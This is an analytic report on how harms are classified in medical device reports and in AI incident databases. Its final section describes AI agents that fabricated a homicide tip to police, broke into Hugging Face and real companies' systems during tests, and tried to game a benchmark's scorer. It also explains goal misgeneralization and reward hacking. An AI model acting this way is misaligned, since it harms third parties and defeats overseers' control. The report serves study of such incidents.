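In one report, the model and all four judges changed the event type from injury to death. A 78-year-old woman with a suspected stroke, who could not understand what staff said to her, was having an MRI scan of her head. A technician went in to ask her to keep still and found that she had vomited and was not breathing. According to the report, the head coil and the camera's position had made it impossible to detect her discomfort. "Death" is surely the right event type, but it doesn't record that the staff couldn't see her properly, which is the problem a hospital would need to fix.

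### Choosing among hundreds of problems

Codes for the device problem are much less consistent than those for event type. Li and colleagues used a list of 487 problem codes but only three event types. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, preferred either the model's or the manufacturer's problem codes in 1,553 of the 1,841 reports, so the two sets must have differed in at least 84% of reports.

Human judges preferred the model's problem codes in 74% of comparisons that were not ties. This figure again describes a sample of disagreements, and a less suitable code is not necessarily wrong. Two judges gave the same verdict 76% of the time, but they would have agreed in about 62% of cases if each had chosen at random, favouring the model 74% of the time.

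Reports on one ultrasound system show how two different codes can be reasonable for the same problem. A faulty component in the probe spoiled the image. The manufacturer tended to assign "poor quality image", while the model tended to assign "defective component", sometimes adding a code for the image. The choice affects the counts. The second most common problem was "poor quality image" under the manufacturers' codes but "defective component", a hardware problem, under the model's.

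Li and colleagues treat this as a gap between the codes and the narratives. But problem codes should record what people observed, and a user sees a bad image rather than a bad component. The manufacturer's code may therefore be the better one, at least where the narrative mentions the image, though some narratives mention only the probe.

A different model, Google's Gemini Flash 3, also disagreed with many of the original codes. *A Framework for LLM-Guided and ISO 5338-Aligned Data Engineering in Medical Device* (Muaz, Janjua and colleagues, 2026) started with 10,000 MAUDE reports and removed duplicates, reports without codes, and reports with catch-all codes such as "Insufficient Information", which left 2,899. Gemini matched the original device problem in 1,728 of them, or 60%, even though the researchers ignored differences at the most detailed level.

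The researchers suggest that the other 40% contained vague narratives and some human coding errors, but the model could also have been wrong. When they tried another model, GPT-OSS-120B, on the 1,728 supposedly clear reports, it got even the broadest category right only 59% of the time.

People can code more consistently in favourable conditions. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two investigators independently applied IMDRF codes to 179 safety notices and reached a kappa of 0.80. The analysis used only the 27 broadest categories of device problem. The notices were also probably easier to code than ordinary reports, because manufacturers issue them to announce a correction, so they should already know what went wrong. The result suggests that trained outsiders can apply the broad categories consistently,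 but the study didn't test the codes manufacturers choose for their own reports.

### Problems that a single report can't show

Some AI problems may never receive a suitable code, because nobody can see them in a single case. Babic and colleagues argue that drift, bias and poor transfer to new populations don't fit the FDA's idea of a malfunction.

Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The device may be working correctly, since about 20 of every 100 patients with that estimate should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 have the disease, it is greatly overestimating the risk. But a report on any one of the 70 healthy patients would look the same as the report on the first patient.

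Several changes can produce this kind of error without any change to the software:

- *Concept drift* is a change in the relationship between patients' characteristics and their outcomes. It could affect a triage tool that developers tested on general hospital admissions and a hospital then used to manage its intensive care queue.
- *Covariate shift* is a change in the patients' characteristics alone. For example, developers might train a glucose monitor on obese younger men and sell it to older men who are not obese.
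- *Bias* can come from a misleading feature in the data. A skin cancer tool that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin could raise more false alarms for pale patients.

The claim is partly right. Statements on the label count as specifications, so a tool labeled as having 95% sensitivity has malfunctioned if it achieves 80% at a new hospital, provided the stated figure applies to that hospital's patients. If the label has no statement about performance for a group of patients, poor results for that group are much harder to classify as a malfunction.

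A manufacturer that discovers such a problem can now record it with IMDRF's codes for AI training and validation. But discovering it requires comparing many patients, and the reports are of little help for that. The location of the event was missing from all 943 reports, so a researcher couldn't use that field to check whether errors clustered in one type of setting. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% of reports on other devices, which makes it harder to see when a tool began to get worse.

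Babic and colleagues also describe an imaginary tool that gives a patient's diabetes risk as log odds, which most people find hard to convert to a probability. A score of 0.8 means a probability of 69%, but a doctor could easily read it as 80%. IMDRF has codes for misleading interfaces like this one, but a doctor who doesn't notice the mistake won't file a report.

### Where the errors come from

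Reports often lack information. The narratives that Li and colleagues used averaged about 120 words, and the shortest was four words long. Manufacturers can't always find out more. DarioHealth wrote in one report that the user had "refused to troubleshoot" with its staff, and according to another report, the user never answered repeated enquiries.

Reporters often use codes that do not identify the cause. In data from openFDA, the FDA's public data service, for late April to late August 2026, "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem" was the fourth most common device problem code, with 72,988 uses. "Insufficient Device Problem Information" was used another 17,981 times. The four most common codes that clearly concern how someone used or handled a device were used 25,752 times in total. A report can have several codes, so these are not counts of reports.

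The gaps are even larger in summary reports, in which a manufacturer can combine many events. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study which found that 57% of these reports recorded no identified device or use problem and 38% gave "insufficient information" as the device problem. Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. The FDA said in 2019 that it was ending its summary reporting programme, but it let some companies continue under exemptions it never made public.

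A problem with a vague code may still be serious. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 9 of the 18 AI devices with an "insufficient information" code, compared with 34 of the 885 without one. This doesn't show that missing information leads to recalls, because a device with many reports is more likely to have at least one vague code and also more likely to have serious problems.

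The Swedish incidents are the best evidence that poor first accounts also lead to wrong codes. Jabin and colleagues write that reporters hardly understood the mechanisms behind the problems, and nearly half of the codes changed after a manufacturer investigated.

The ultrasound reports show that two codes can fit the same event. The length of the code list may cause much of the disagreement, but none of these studies tested this by giving coders the same reports with a long list and a short one. The high agreement on safety notices is consistent with this explanation, but the clearer texts those coders had could also explain it.

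MAUDE's event types have no option for use error, so a manufacturer reporting a user's harmless mistake with a glucose meter has to choose between "malfunction" and a vague label such as "other". The Dario reports show that this happens, but nobody has measured how often.

Manufacturers code the reports on their own products, and according to MedTech Dive they file more than 95% of all reports. They have an interest in how the reports look, but the evidence that this distorts the codes is weak. Muaz and colleagues call many narratives "strategically non-committal" and say that companies write them this way to avoid liability, but they cite other work for this and did not measure it.

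The evidence that companies have failed to pass reports on to the FDA is better than the evidence that they choose flattering codes for the reports they do file. Between 2002 and 2013, 32,000 women reported problems with Essure, a permanent contraceptive device, to its manufacturer, but the FDA received only 1,023 reports.

Some coding errors even make the manufacturer look worse. DarioHealth filed users' mistakes as malfunctions of its own meter, and in Sweden manufacturers' investigations reclassified six apparent human errors as technical ones. A test for bias would give independent coders the same evidence the manufacturer had and check whether they blamed the device more often than the manufacturer did.

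If a manufacturer never gets the device back, or never sees the software's logs, its conclusion about the cause is presumably less reliable. The Swedish results make this plausible because they show how much an investigation can change the codes. But Jabin and colleagues, who compared codes before and after an investigation, did not test whether having the device made a difference. To measure the effect, researchers would have to take cases where the manufacturer reached a conclusion without the device, examine the device afterwards, and count how often the conclusion changed.

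## How AI incident databases record causes

People who classify AI incidents seldom have a manufacturer's investigation to check their first impressions against, so the designers of each classification scheme had to decide what its users may infer from news stories. The designers also decided, sometimes unintentionally, how to classify incidents in which a system worked well but still caused harm.

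### A scheme that starts from failure

*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) presented Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), one of the schemes AIID hosts, as a way to infer technical causes that news stories leave out. A coder records the system's goal, then the technology used to build it, then the technical reasons it failed. News stories nearly always reveal the goal, but outsiders seldom know why the system failed. The coder therefore looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and uses expert knowledge and the labels on those incidents to infer the likely technology. The coder then searches for systems with similar technology to help infer the likely cause of failure.

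Pittaras and McGregor work through an incident in which Facebook translated a Palestinian man's Arabic "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. They compare the case with two other translation incidents and label the failures "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data". Both labels are plausible, because Arabic has many dialects and is hard to translate by machine. But the news passages they quote establish only that the translation was wrong, not that more data would have corrected it.

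Coders mark a label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they think it probable. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were potential. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known failure is "Generalization Failure" (68 incidents), which roughly means that a system performs badly on unfamiliar inputs. An outsider can sometimes recognise this from the system's mistakes. The most common potential failure is "Limited Dataset" (26 incidents), which an outsider could hardly confirm without seeing the training data. The distinction is a strength of the scheme because it lets analysts exclude the less certain labels.

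The method can spread wrong guesses, because a mistaken label on one translation incident becomes evidence about the next. Pittaras and McGregor also plan to show new coders the labels others have chosen. This could bring in useful expertise, but agreement between those coders would then be weaker evidence that a label is correct.

GMF has no obvious place to record a harm caused by a system that worked. AIID defines a known failure as one that almost certainly contributes to "the AI system failure referenced in the incident", so a coder who fills in the field is assuming that the system failed. For the Crosetto fraud, the coder could leave the field empty or look for a technical label that roughly fits. The second most common known failure, "Unsafe Exposure or Access" (47 incidents), seems broad enough to cover a voice generator that works well and is available to anyone. Using it that way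 would put missing safeguards in the same class as faulty software, which is also a drawback of Raji and colleagues' definition of failure.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) criticises much earlier work for concentrating on technical failures, and uses the term "sociotechnical failure modes" instead. This term also covers causes involving people and organisations, but it still describes every cause as a failure.

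### CSET's six mechanisms

Coders using an older scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, could record that a system had behaved as expected. They chose "Deliberate or expected" if the system had acted more or less as at least one responsible party expected, and "Accident" if the harm came from unexpected behaviour. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives the results for 100 incidents. Coders labelled 72 of them accidents and only four deliberate or expected, and found 24 unclear.

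The label "Deliberate or expected" is awkward because it would apply both to a weapon that killed its intended target and to a system that worked as planned but had side effects nobody foresaw. Both systems worked, but the first case calls for limits on the weapon's use and the second for better planning.

CSET's second taxonomy defines AI harm without requiring a failure. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, somebody or something must have experienced harm that an annotator can directly link to an AI system's behaviour. Researchers applied this framework to more than 200 incidents, and Hoffmann used that work to identify six ways AI causes harm. The last column of the table is an inference from Hoffmann's definitions and examples.

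| Mechanism | What happens | Did the system work? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | Usually |
| AI misuse | A malicious user turns a system against its developer's intentions | Usually |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker exploits a weakness in the system | Its task may have worked while its security failed |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions, gets worse or produces biased output | No |
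| Failure of human oversight | A supervisor doesn't notice or overrule a bad output | Often not |
| Integration harm | A system does its job in a setting where doing so has harmful side effects | Yes |

Hoffmann uses "misuse" more narrowly than others often do, to mean only malicious use. This excludes a student's use of a chatbot to do homework, even if the student learns less as a result.

Integration harm is the most useful addition because it gives coders a category for unintended harm from a system that didn't fail. One of Hoffmann's examples is software that Starbucks used to schedule shifts according to predicted customer traffic. It saved the company money, but workers' shifts kept changing, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. A more accurate forecast might have made this worse by giving the software more reasons to change the schedule. The workers needed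 software whose objective gave some weight to predictable hours.

Another example is ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire by sound. After Chicago's police adopted the system, it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then responded more slowly to emergency calls and were less likely to arrest anyone. This is integration harm if the alerts were mostly correct and the police had too few officers to answer them all. If many alerts were false, the system also failed at its task, and better detection would help. Hoffmann doesn't give the share of false alerts, so the integration harm label depends partly on an unstated assumption about how well the system worked.

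Hoffmann checked whether the six mechanisms fitted newer incidents by applying them to a random sample of 200 incidents from AIID. AI failure contributed to 89 of them (45%), more than any other mechanism. Given the sample size, the share for the whole database could reasonably be between 38% and 51%.

Some of the other 111 incidents involved systems that failed. In the English-test case, the voice recognition software surely failed, but Hoffmann uses the case to illustrate a failure of human oversight. A coder could record both mechanisms, but if the coder recorded only oversight, a count of "AI failures" would leave out the case.

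In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse. The Crosetto fraud would probably be one of these, because nobody has established whether the callers used an ordinary voice generator or one built for criminals. The uncertainty hardly matters for a count of working systems, since the generator worked either way. It matters much more for the remedy, because a legitimate provider could add safeguards, while a developer who sells to criminals would not want to.

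Hoffmann also assumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise, because outsiders can rarely see how a company made its decisions. This is fair to companies, but it probably means that some cases of recklessness, or even intent, are classified as integration harm.

### Opposite causes in one MIT domain

The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies AI risks using two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy covers who or what caused a risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. The domain taxonomy divides risks into seven domains, which now contain 24 subdomains. A language model applies both taxonomies to reports in the AI Incident Database (AIID).

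Domain 7, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", includes both subdomain 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or cyberattacks, and subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness". Making systems more capable would help with 7.3 but could make 7.2 worse. A reader therefore could not tell from a rise in the domain 7 total whether systems had become less reliable or more dangerous.

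The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page has counts for 988 incidents as of July 2026:

| Subdomain | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 253 |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 |
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 115 |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 105 |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 84 |
| All of domain 7 except 7.3 | 8 |

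The last row is the domain's total of 261 minus 253. At most eight incidents, under 1% of the 988, can therefore be in 7.2, so the total for domain 7 is for now almost entirely a count of systems that weren't good enough. The bigger risk is that a rise in incidents of dangerous capability could go unnoticed in this total. If they tripled from three to nine, domain 7 would grow by only 2%.

The low count for 7.2 omits some harms caused by competent systems, because 7.2 concerns capabilities that could cause mass harm and the model has to choose one subdomain for each incident. A convincing voice clone, for example, goes into 4.3 with the other frauds. Similarly, 7.3 omits some malfunctions, such as the Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer, which is in 3.1.

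The causal taxonomy doesn't solve the problem, because it has no field for whether the system worked. The model classified AI as the main cause of 699 incidents, a human as the cause of 281, and something else as the cause of eight. It also classified 416 incidents as intentional. At least 127 of these must have AI as their main cause, because only 289 incidents had a human or other cause. An incident with AI as its main cause is therefore not necessarily one in which the AI failed.

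### Who drove the harm

Allmendinger and colleagues also used MIT's subdomains, but wrote their own rules for choosing between them. They combined records from AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, labeled them all. For every label, it had to copy a supporting quotation from the incident records or the articles they linked to, and it was not allowed to use other knowledge.

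When two subdomains seem to fit, the coder first decides whether a person deliberately used AI to cause the harm. If so, the incident belongs in domain 4. If the system failed or misbehaved by itself, the incident belongs in domain 3 or 7. Later rules separate wrong information (3.1) from wrong actions (7.3), so a chatbot's false refund policy goes in domain 3 and a car's failure to brake goes in domain 7.

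Starting with the person works well for fraud, because the coder only needs to know that someone used the cloned voice to deceive, not how good it was. The rule is less helpful for the Starbucks scheduler, where nobody intended harm and nothing obviously broke. The coder would have to look elsewhere in the list and would probably choose 6.2, which covers worse working conditions.

A separate field records whether the harm arose from the system's intended purpose or from misuse. Coders must base the answer on the use that led to the harm, "not on whether the system worked". That leaves four possible combinations, and the field distinguishes only the rows of this table:

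| | System worked | System failed |
|---|---|---|
| Used for its purpose | A scheduler saves money and disrupts workers' lives | A chatbot misstates a refund policy |
| Misused | A fraudster clones a minister's voice | A customer-service bot gives a nonsensical diagnosis |

This is a sensible choice for people who work from news stories, since a story is more likely to describe what someone did with a system than how well it performed. The choice also avoids treating misuse as evidence of a malfunction. But "used for its purpose" covers both the scheduler and the chatbot, although the chatbot needs correcting and the scheduler needs a new objective.

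Allmendinger and colleagues don't report how the 9,001 incidents divide between intended use and misuse. The closest figure is for domain 4, "Malicious actors and misuse", which contains 3,828 incidents, or 43%. This would be a poor substitute because domain 4 includes some intended use, such as running a "nudify" app for its evident purpose, and excludes innocent misuse, such as asking a customer-service bot for a diagnosis.

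The most informative field for separating the causes may be the one for where the harm first arose, which the codebook calls the "impact layer". It has three values:

- *Capability*: the harm arose in the system's own output or behaviour, for example through an error, a biased result or a failure to perform.
- *Human interaction*: the harm arose where people used or met the system. This includes a working system that someone turned against a victim.
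- *Systemic*: the harm arose in something wider, such as the labour market or the information ecosystem.

In this codebook, "capability" mostly means that the system performed badly. A researcher who searched for that label to find harms from competent performance would get mainly errors and biased outputs, and would miss the Crosetto fraud, which belongs under "human interaction".

One of the paper's examples shows why having more than one field helps. In April 2026, hackers persuaded an AI support assistant on Instagram to link other people's accounts to the hackers' email addresses, and took over accounts including the former Obama White House account. The paper codes the risk as a security vulnerability, which it groups with system failures, but places the harm in the human-interaction layer. Each label captures part of what happened, because the assistant competently did what the hackers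 asked, but the service failed to establish whether they owned the accounts.

In the part of the study that compares incidents with company filings, 730 of 796 system failures arose at the capability layer and 66 arose elsewhere, so the two fields don't fully duplicate each other.

### How often the coders agree

Two experts coded ten AIID incidents for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Each worked alone from the same reports, and they then discussed their differences to agree on final labels. Before the discussion, their agreement was low on the severity of harm (weighted kappa 0.31) and moderate on the risk level under the EU's AI Act (0.56). Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as when one expert rates severity as 2 and the other as 3.

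The causal, domain and subdomain labels have no natural order, so the MIT team counted exact matches when comparing eight language models with the experts' final labels. On the causal labels, every model matched the final labels more often than the experts had first matched each other. On domains, most models did about as well as the experts. On subdomains, the models that did worse than the experts fell short by about one incident.

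In a sample of ten incidents, each incident counts for ten percentage points, so small differences are meaningless. If two experts agreed on seven of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement would be about 35% to 93%. The MIT team treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

The comparison also favours the models, because the "human" score measures how often the two experts initially agreed with each other, while the models are scored against final labels that both experts helped to write. If the experts initially agree on six of ten incidents and each gives way on two of the other four, each expert matches the final labels on eight. A model that matches seven would beat the human score of six despite doing worse than either expert. A fairer test would score both the models and the two experts against labels from a third person.

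For the EU risk levels, four of the eight models initially did worse than chance. The team asked Claude Opus 4.6, which was not one of those four, to suggest clearer instructions. With the new instructions, Opus matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five taxonomies. But the team developed and tested them on the same ten incidents, so some of the improvement may not carry over to others. The team plans to set aside other incidents for later checks.

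Allmendinger and colleagues had a larger sample. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model from the same company, independently recoded a tenth of the incidents. Kappa between the two models over three runs was:

| Label | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Type of risk | 0.88–0.90 |
| Who or what suffered the harm | 0.76–0.83 |
| Where the harm arose | 0.73–0.80 |
| Provider | 0.86–0.92 |
| Deployer | 0.66–0.84 |

These values are high for such difficult judgements. Agreement was lower on where the harm arose, the label that comes closest to separating systems that failed from systems that worked. The paper has no separate kappa for intended use and misuse.

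The agreement shows that the models apply the codebook consistently, but consistency is compatible with shared mistakes. Suppose two coders choose between "worked" and "failed", and each is right 80% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree 100% of the time but are still right only 80% of the time, so the second pair looks much more reliable than the first even though it isn't.

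Two models from the same company are more likely than most pairs to make the same mistakes. They probably learned from overlapping data through similar training methods, and here they also received the same instructions and articles. If both tend to treat "the chatbot told him" as evidence of an error, comparing their answers won't reveal the mistake. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens. A model from a different company would be a better check, though it could make some of the same mistakes.

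Comparison with a human coder provides even better evidence. On 100 incidents, the larger model's labels had a kappa of 0.92 with a human coder's, so the model is unlikely to be badly misreading the codebook overall. But this figure covers all the labels together, so agreement on one label could be much lower. If it were a simple average of five labels, four could be at 0.96 and the fifth at only 0.76.

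The human also can't correct an article that is wrong. In the Swedish study of health IT, two people agreed closely on the cause in each first report, but nearly half of those causes changed after the manufacturer investigated. The quotations that the codebook requires are useful for checking the coder, but they only show that somebody wrote that a system malfunctioned and don't establish what the system did.

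### What reaches the news

The mix of causes in a database also depends on which incidents its editors could find. The table compares the two largest domains relevant here across four collections. The second row comes from an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, and its total is estimated from the published percentages.

| Collection | Malicious actors and misuse (4) | AI safety, failures and limitations (7) |
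|---|---|---|
| AIID's MIT page, 988 incidents | 29% | 26% |
| MIT tracker, about 1,200 incidents | 35% | 22% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues, all 9,001 incidents | 43% | 13% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues, 1,901 incidents matched to company filings | 8% | 30% |

The first three rows could differ because of how the incidents were coded as well as the incidents themselves. The last two rows make a better comparison because the same coder applied the same rules to both. Malicious use was more than three times as common as domain 7 in the full collection, but domain 7 was nearly four times as common as malicious use among incidents that the researchers could match to US Securities and Exchange Commission filings.

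One reason is that people who report a fraud often can't name the company whose AI the fraudster used. No provider or deployer was identifiable for 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents in domain 4, and most of the other 2,122 involved no company that files with the commission. Failures are much more common than malicious use among the matched incidents, but the reverse is true in the full collection.

Journalists choose which incidents to cover before the databases record them. Hoffmann warns that AIID overrepresents attention-grabbing events and subjects of current debate, and suggests that integration harm may be underrepresented compared with misuse. Allmendinger and colleagues add that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The companies' own filings do little to correct these biases. In the matched group, companies used them to report only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

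Integration harm is especially easy to miss because it often has no single event to report. An evaluation found the slower police responses in Chicago by comparing years of records, and no individual late arrival would have revealed them. Paeth and colleagues describe a similar problem with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against thousands of families. It is hard to establish when the algorithm's role began or the harm ended, and editors could reasonably treat the scandal as one incident or a separate one for each family.

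Repeated malfunctions are hard to count. Paeth and colleagues point out that a chatbot with millions of users can give false answers to thousands of people even if it seldom makes a mistake. A newspaper might cover one of these answers, or none. Successful frauds that use a synthetic voice can also go unreported if the victims never learn that the voice was fake.

These gaps make trends hard to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the share of incidents involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share involving a lack of capability or robustness fell. In the tracker's earlier figures, malicious actors accounted for 57% of the incidents reported in 2025. AI may have become more reliable, but the share of failures could also have fallen simply because reports of fraud increased. If a database received 50 reports of failures every year while reports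 of fraud rose from 50 to 150, the share of failures would fall from 50% to 25%.

### Does harm rise with capability?

Hoffmann concludes from this kind of data that harm has so far correlated only weakly with capability. Hoffmann cites the many incidents that involved simple systems, such as the Arkansas care algorithm, but doesn't calculate a correlation.

These examples show that AI can do serious harm without being large or sophisticated, but showing a correlation between sophistication and harm would require more evidence. An incident database contains only systems that somebody has linked to harm or a near miss, so researchers can't use it alone to compare those systems with ones that caused neither. They also need to know how many systems of each kind exist, or how much people use them. If 1,000 simple systems cause 100 incidents and 10 advanced ones cause 50, simple systems account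 for two-thirds of the incidents, but an advanced system causes 50 times as many on average as a simple one (5 compared with 0.1).

Selective reporting can even reverse a pattern. Imagine 400 incidents divided equally among four groups, so that severity has nothing to do with capability:

| | Severe harm | Minor harm |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced system | 100 | 100 |
| Simple system | 100 | 100, none reported |

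Suppose journalists cover every incident involving an advanced system, because readers are interested in those systems, but cover incidents involving simple systems only if the harm is severe. In a database built from their reports, half of the incidents with advanced systems might be severe, compared with all of those with simple systems. A researcher who used the database to study severity would conclude that simple systems do worse harm.

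It is unclear whether incident databases overstate or understate the danger from capability. Interest in generative AI probably leads the news to cover more incidents with advanced systems, which would make capability look more dangerous than it is. Unrecognised deepfakes would have the opposite effect, because the most convincing ones are the least likely to be reported as AI.

The meaning of "capability" also matters. Hoffmann is partly criticising policies that measure a model's danger by the computing power needed to train it. A voice generator may take far less computing power to train than a leading chatbot and still be extremely good at imitating a minister. Harm could therefore depend heavily on how well a system does one particular task and have little to do with the model's size.

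Generative systems are more prominent in newer data. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, after rising sharply since 2022. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in their sample of SEC registrants except Alphabet, Google's parent. Neither finding shows that more capable systems are more dangerous per use, because these products have also gained huge numbers of users. But the findings do make it risky to assume that Hoffmann's "so far" still holds.

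Hoffmann's policy argument needs much less evidence than the claim about correlation. Government rules that covered only the models trained with the most computing power would not have applied to the Arkansas algorithm or the Starbucks scheduler, whether or not the correlation holds.

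## AI agents that competently did what nobody wanted

Software that allocates home care or schedules shifts has one job, and a coder can ask whether it did that job well. That question is harder to answer for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions of their own, such as browsing websites, running programs or sending messages. An agent can take each action skilfully in pursuit of something that neither its provider nor its user wanted.

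On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page had a tip form. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website gave no description, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes.

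As form-filling, this was competent. The model recognised what the form was for and wrote the kind of thing a witness might write. It was also a fabricated statement in a murder case. A coder who had to record whether the system worked could defend either answer, and would learn more by asking which of these explanations fits:

| Explanation | What happened | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The agent aimed at the right thing and got it wrong | More skill or better information |
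| Wrong goal | The agent competently pursued something nobody had asked for | Different training, or limits on what the agent can do |
| Misconfigured environment | Somebody gave the agent the wrong access or false facts about its situation | A corrected set-up |
| Harmful instruction | A person asked for the harm and the agent complied | Refusal, or restricted access |

### Skill in pursuit of the wrong goal

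Researchers studied competent pursuit of a wrong goal well before agents were in wide use, and called one form of it goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

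The reward had been correct throughout, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. But in training, going right had always led to the coin, so training could not separate the two goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and kept collecting penalties.

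In CoinRun, the agent kept its skill. Without it, the agent would have run into the first obstacle. More practice at jumping would only have made the agent reach the wrong place more reliably.

Reward hacking can look the same as goal misgeneralization from the outside, but it arises from faulty scoring, which lets the system earn a high score in a way its designers did not intend. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs to know how the developers trained the system, and incident reports seldom include that information. A coder can more often establish what an agent was trying to achieve than how it came to pursue that goal.

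### Three cases from 2026

The Philadelphia tip was the mildest of three cases in which the people involved chose different labels. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, examined what the agents did and why.

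Later that month, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident and changed Anthropic's explanation. A month later, Anthropic disclosed the Philadelphia tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

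| | Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents did well | Organised hundreds of agents and got deep into another company's systems | Found ways into real systems and stuck to the exercise for hours | Understood the form and wrote a plausible message |
| What failed | Isolation, monitoring, and the agents' restraint | Isolation, and the models' handling of signs that their targets were real | The instructions, and the model's judgement |
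| Who set up the environment | OpenAI, with a benchmark that others wrote | An outside partner, with prompts from Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Labels | METR: misalignment. OpenAI: "existing safeguards failed" | Anthropic in July: "harness and operational failure"; in September: misalignment | Anthropic: "unintended model actions". Police: "false information" |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks each agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The ExploitGym paper estimates that roughly 30% to 40% of these tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

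The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported OpenAI's early account that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so they could get a pass on tasks they could not solve.

Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, which points to a wrong goal. But a mistaken belief about the scoring also contributed. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. They held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, but OpenAI was using no such check. Better-informed agents would probably have cheated on the test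 and left Hugging Face alone.

The set-up also mattered. OpenAI restarted its experiments on July 7, after agents had overloaded an internal system on July 4 and prompted a security investigation. The company then did not notice the attack on Hugging Face as it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR agrees that impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat. In LessWrong's discussion of METR's report, one commenter called the benchmark "a significant causal factor in and of itself" and wanted its users to retire it. The set-up explains why the agents looked for a way around the test, but not why they went through another company's systems when they could have reported that the task was impossible.

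The source of the instructions is unclear. Agents gave each other assignments, and one researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that joined the attack may have treated another agent's message as an order.

### A label that changed in six weeks

In Anthropic's tests, each model had to find hidden information by breaking into a fictional organisation's systems. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, Irregular. Anthropic had also set no limits on where the models could look.

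Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped once it concluded the system was real. In the incident Anthropic found later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task.

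On July 30, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model. Anthropic reasoned that the models had received false information and had, arguably reasonably, acted on it. In September, it withdrew this judgement and identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, which means continuing to pursue a task even when that could do harm.

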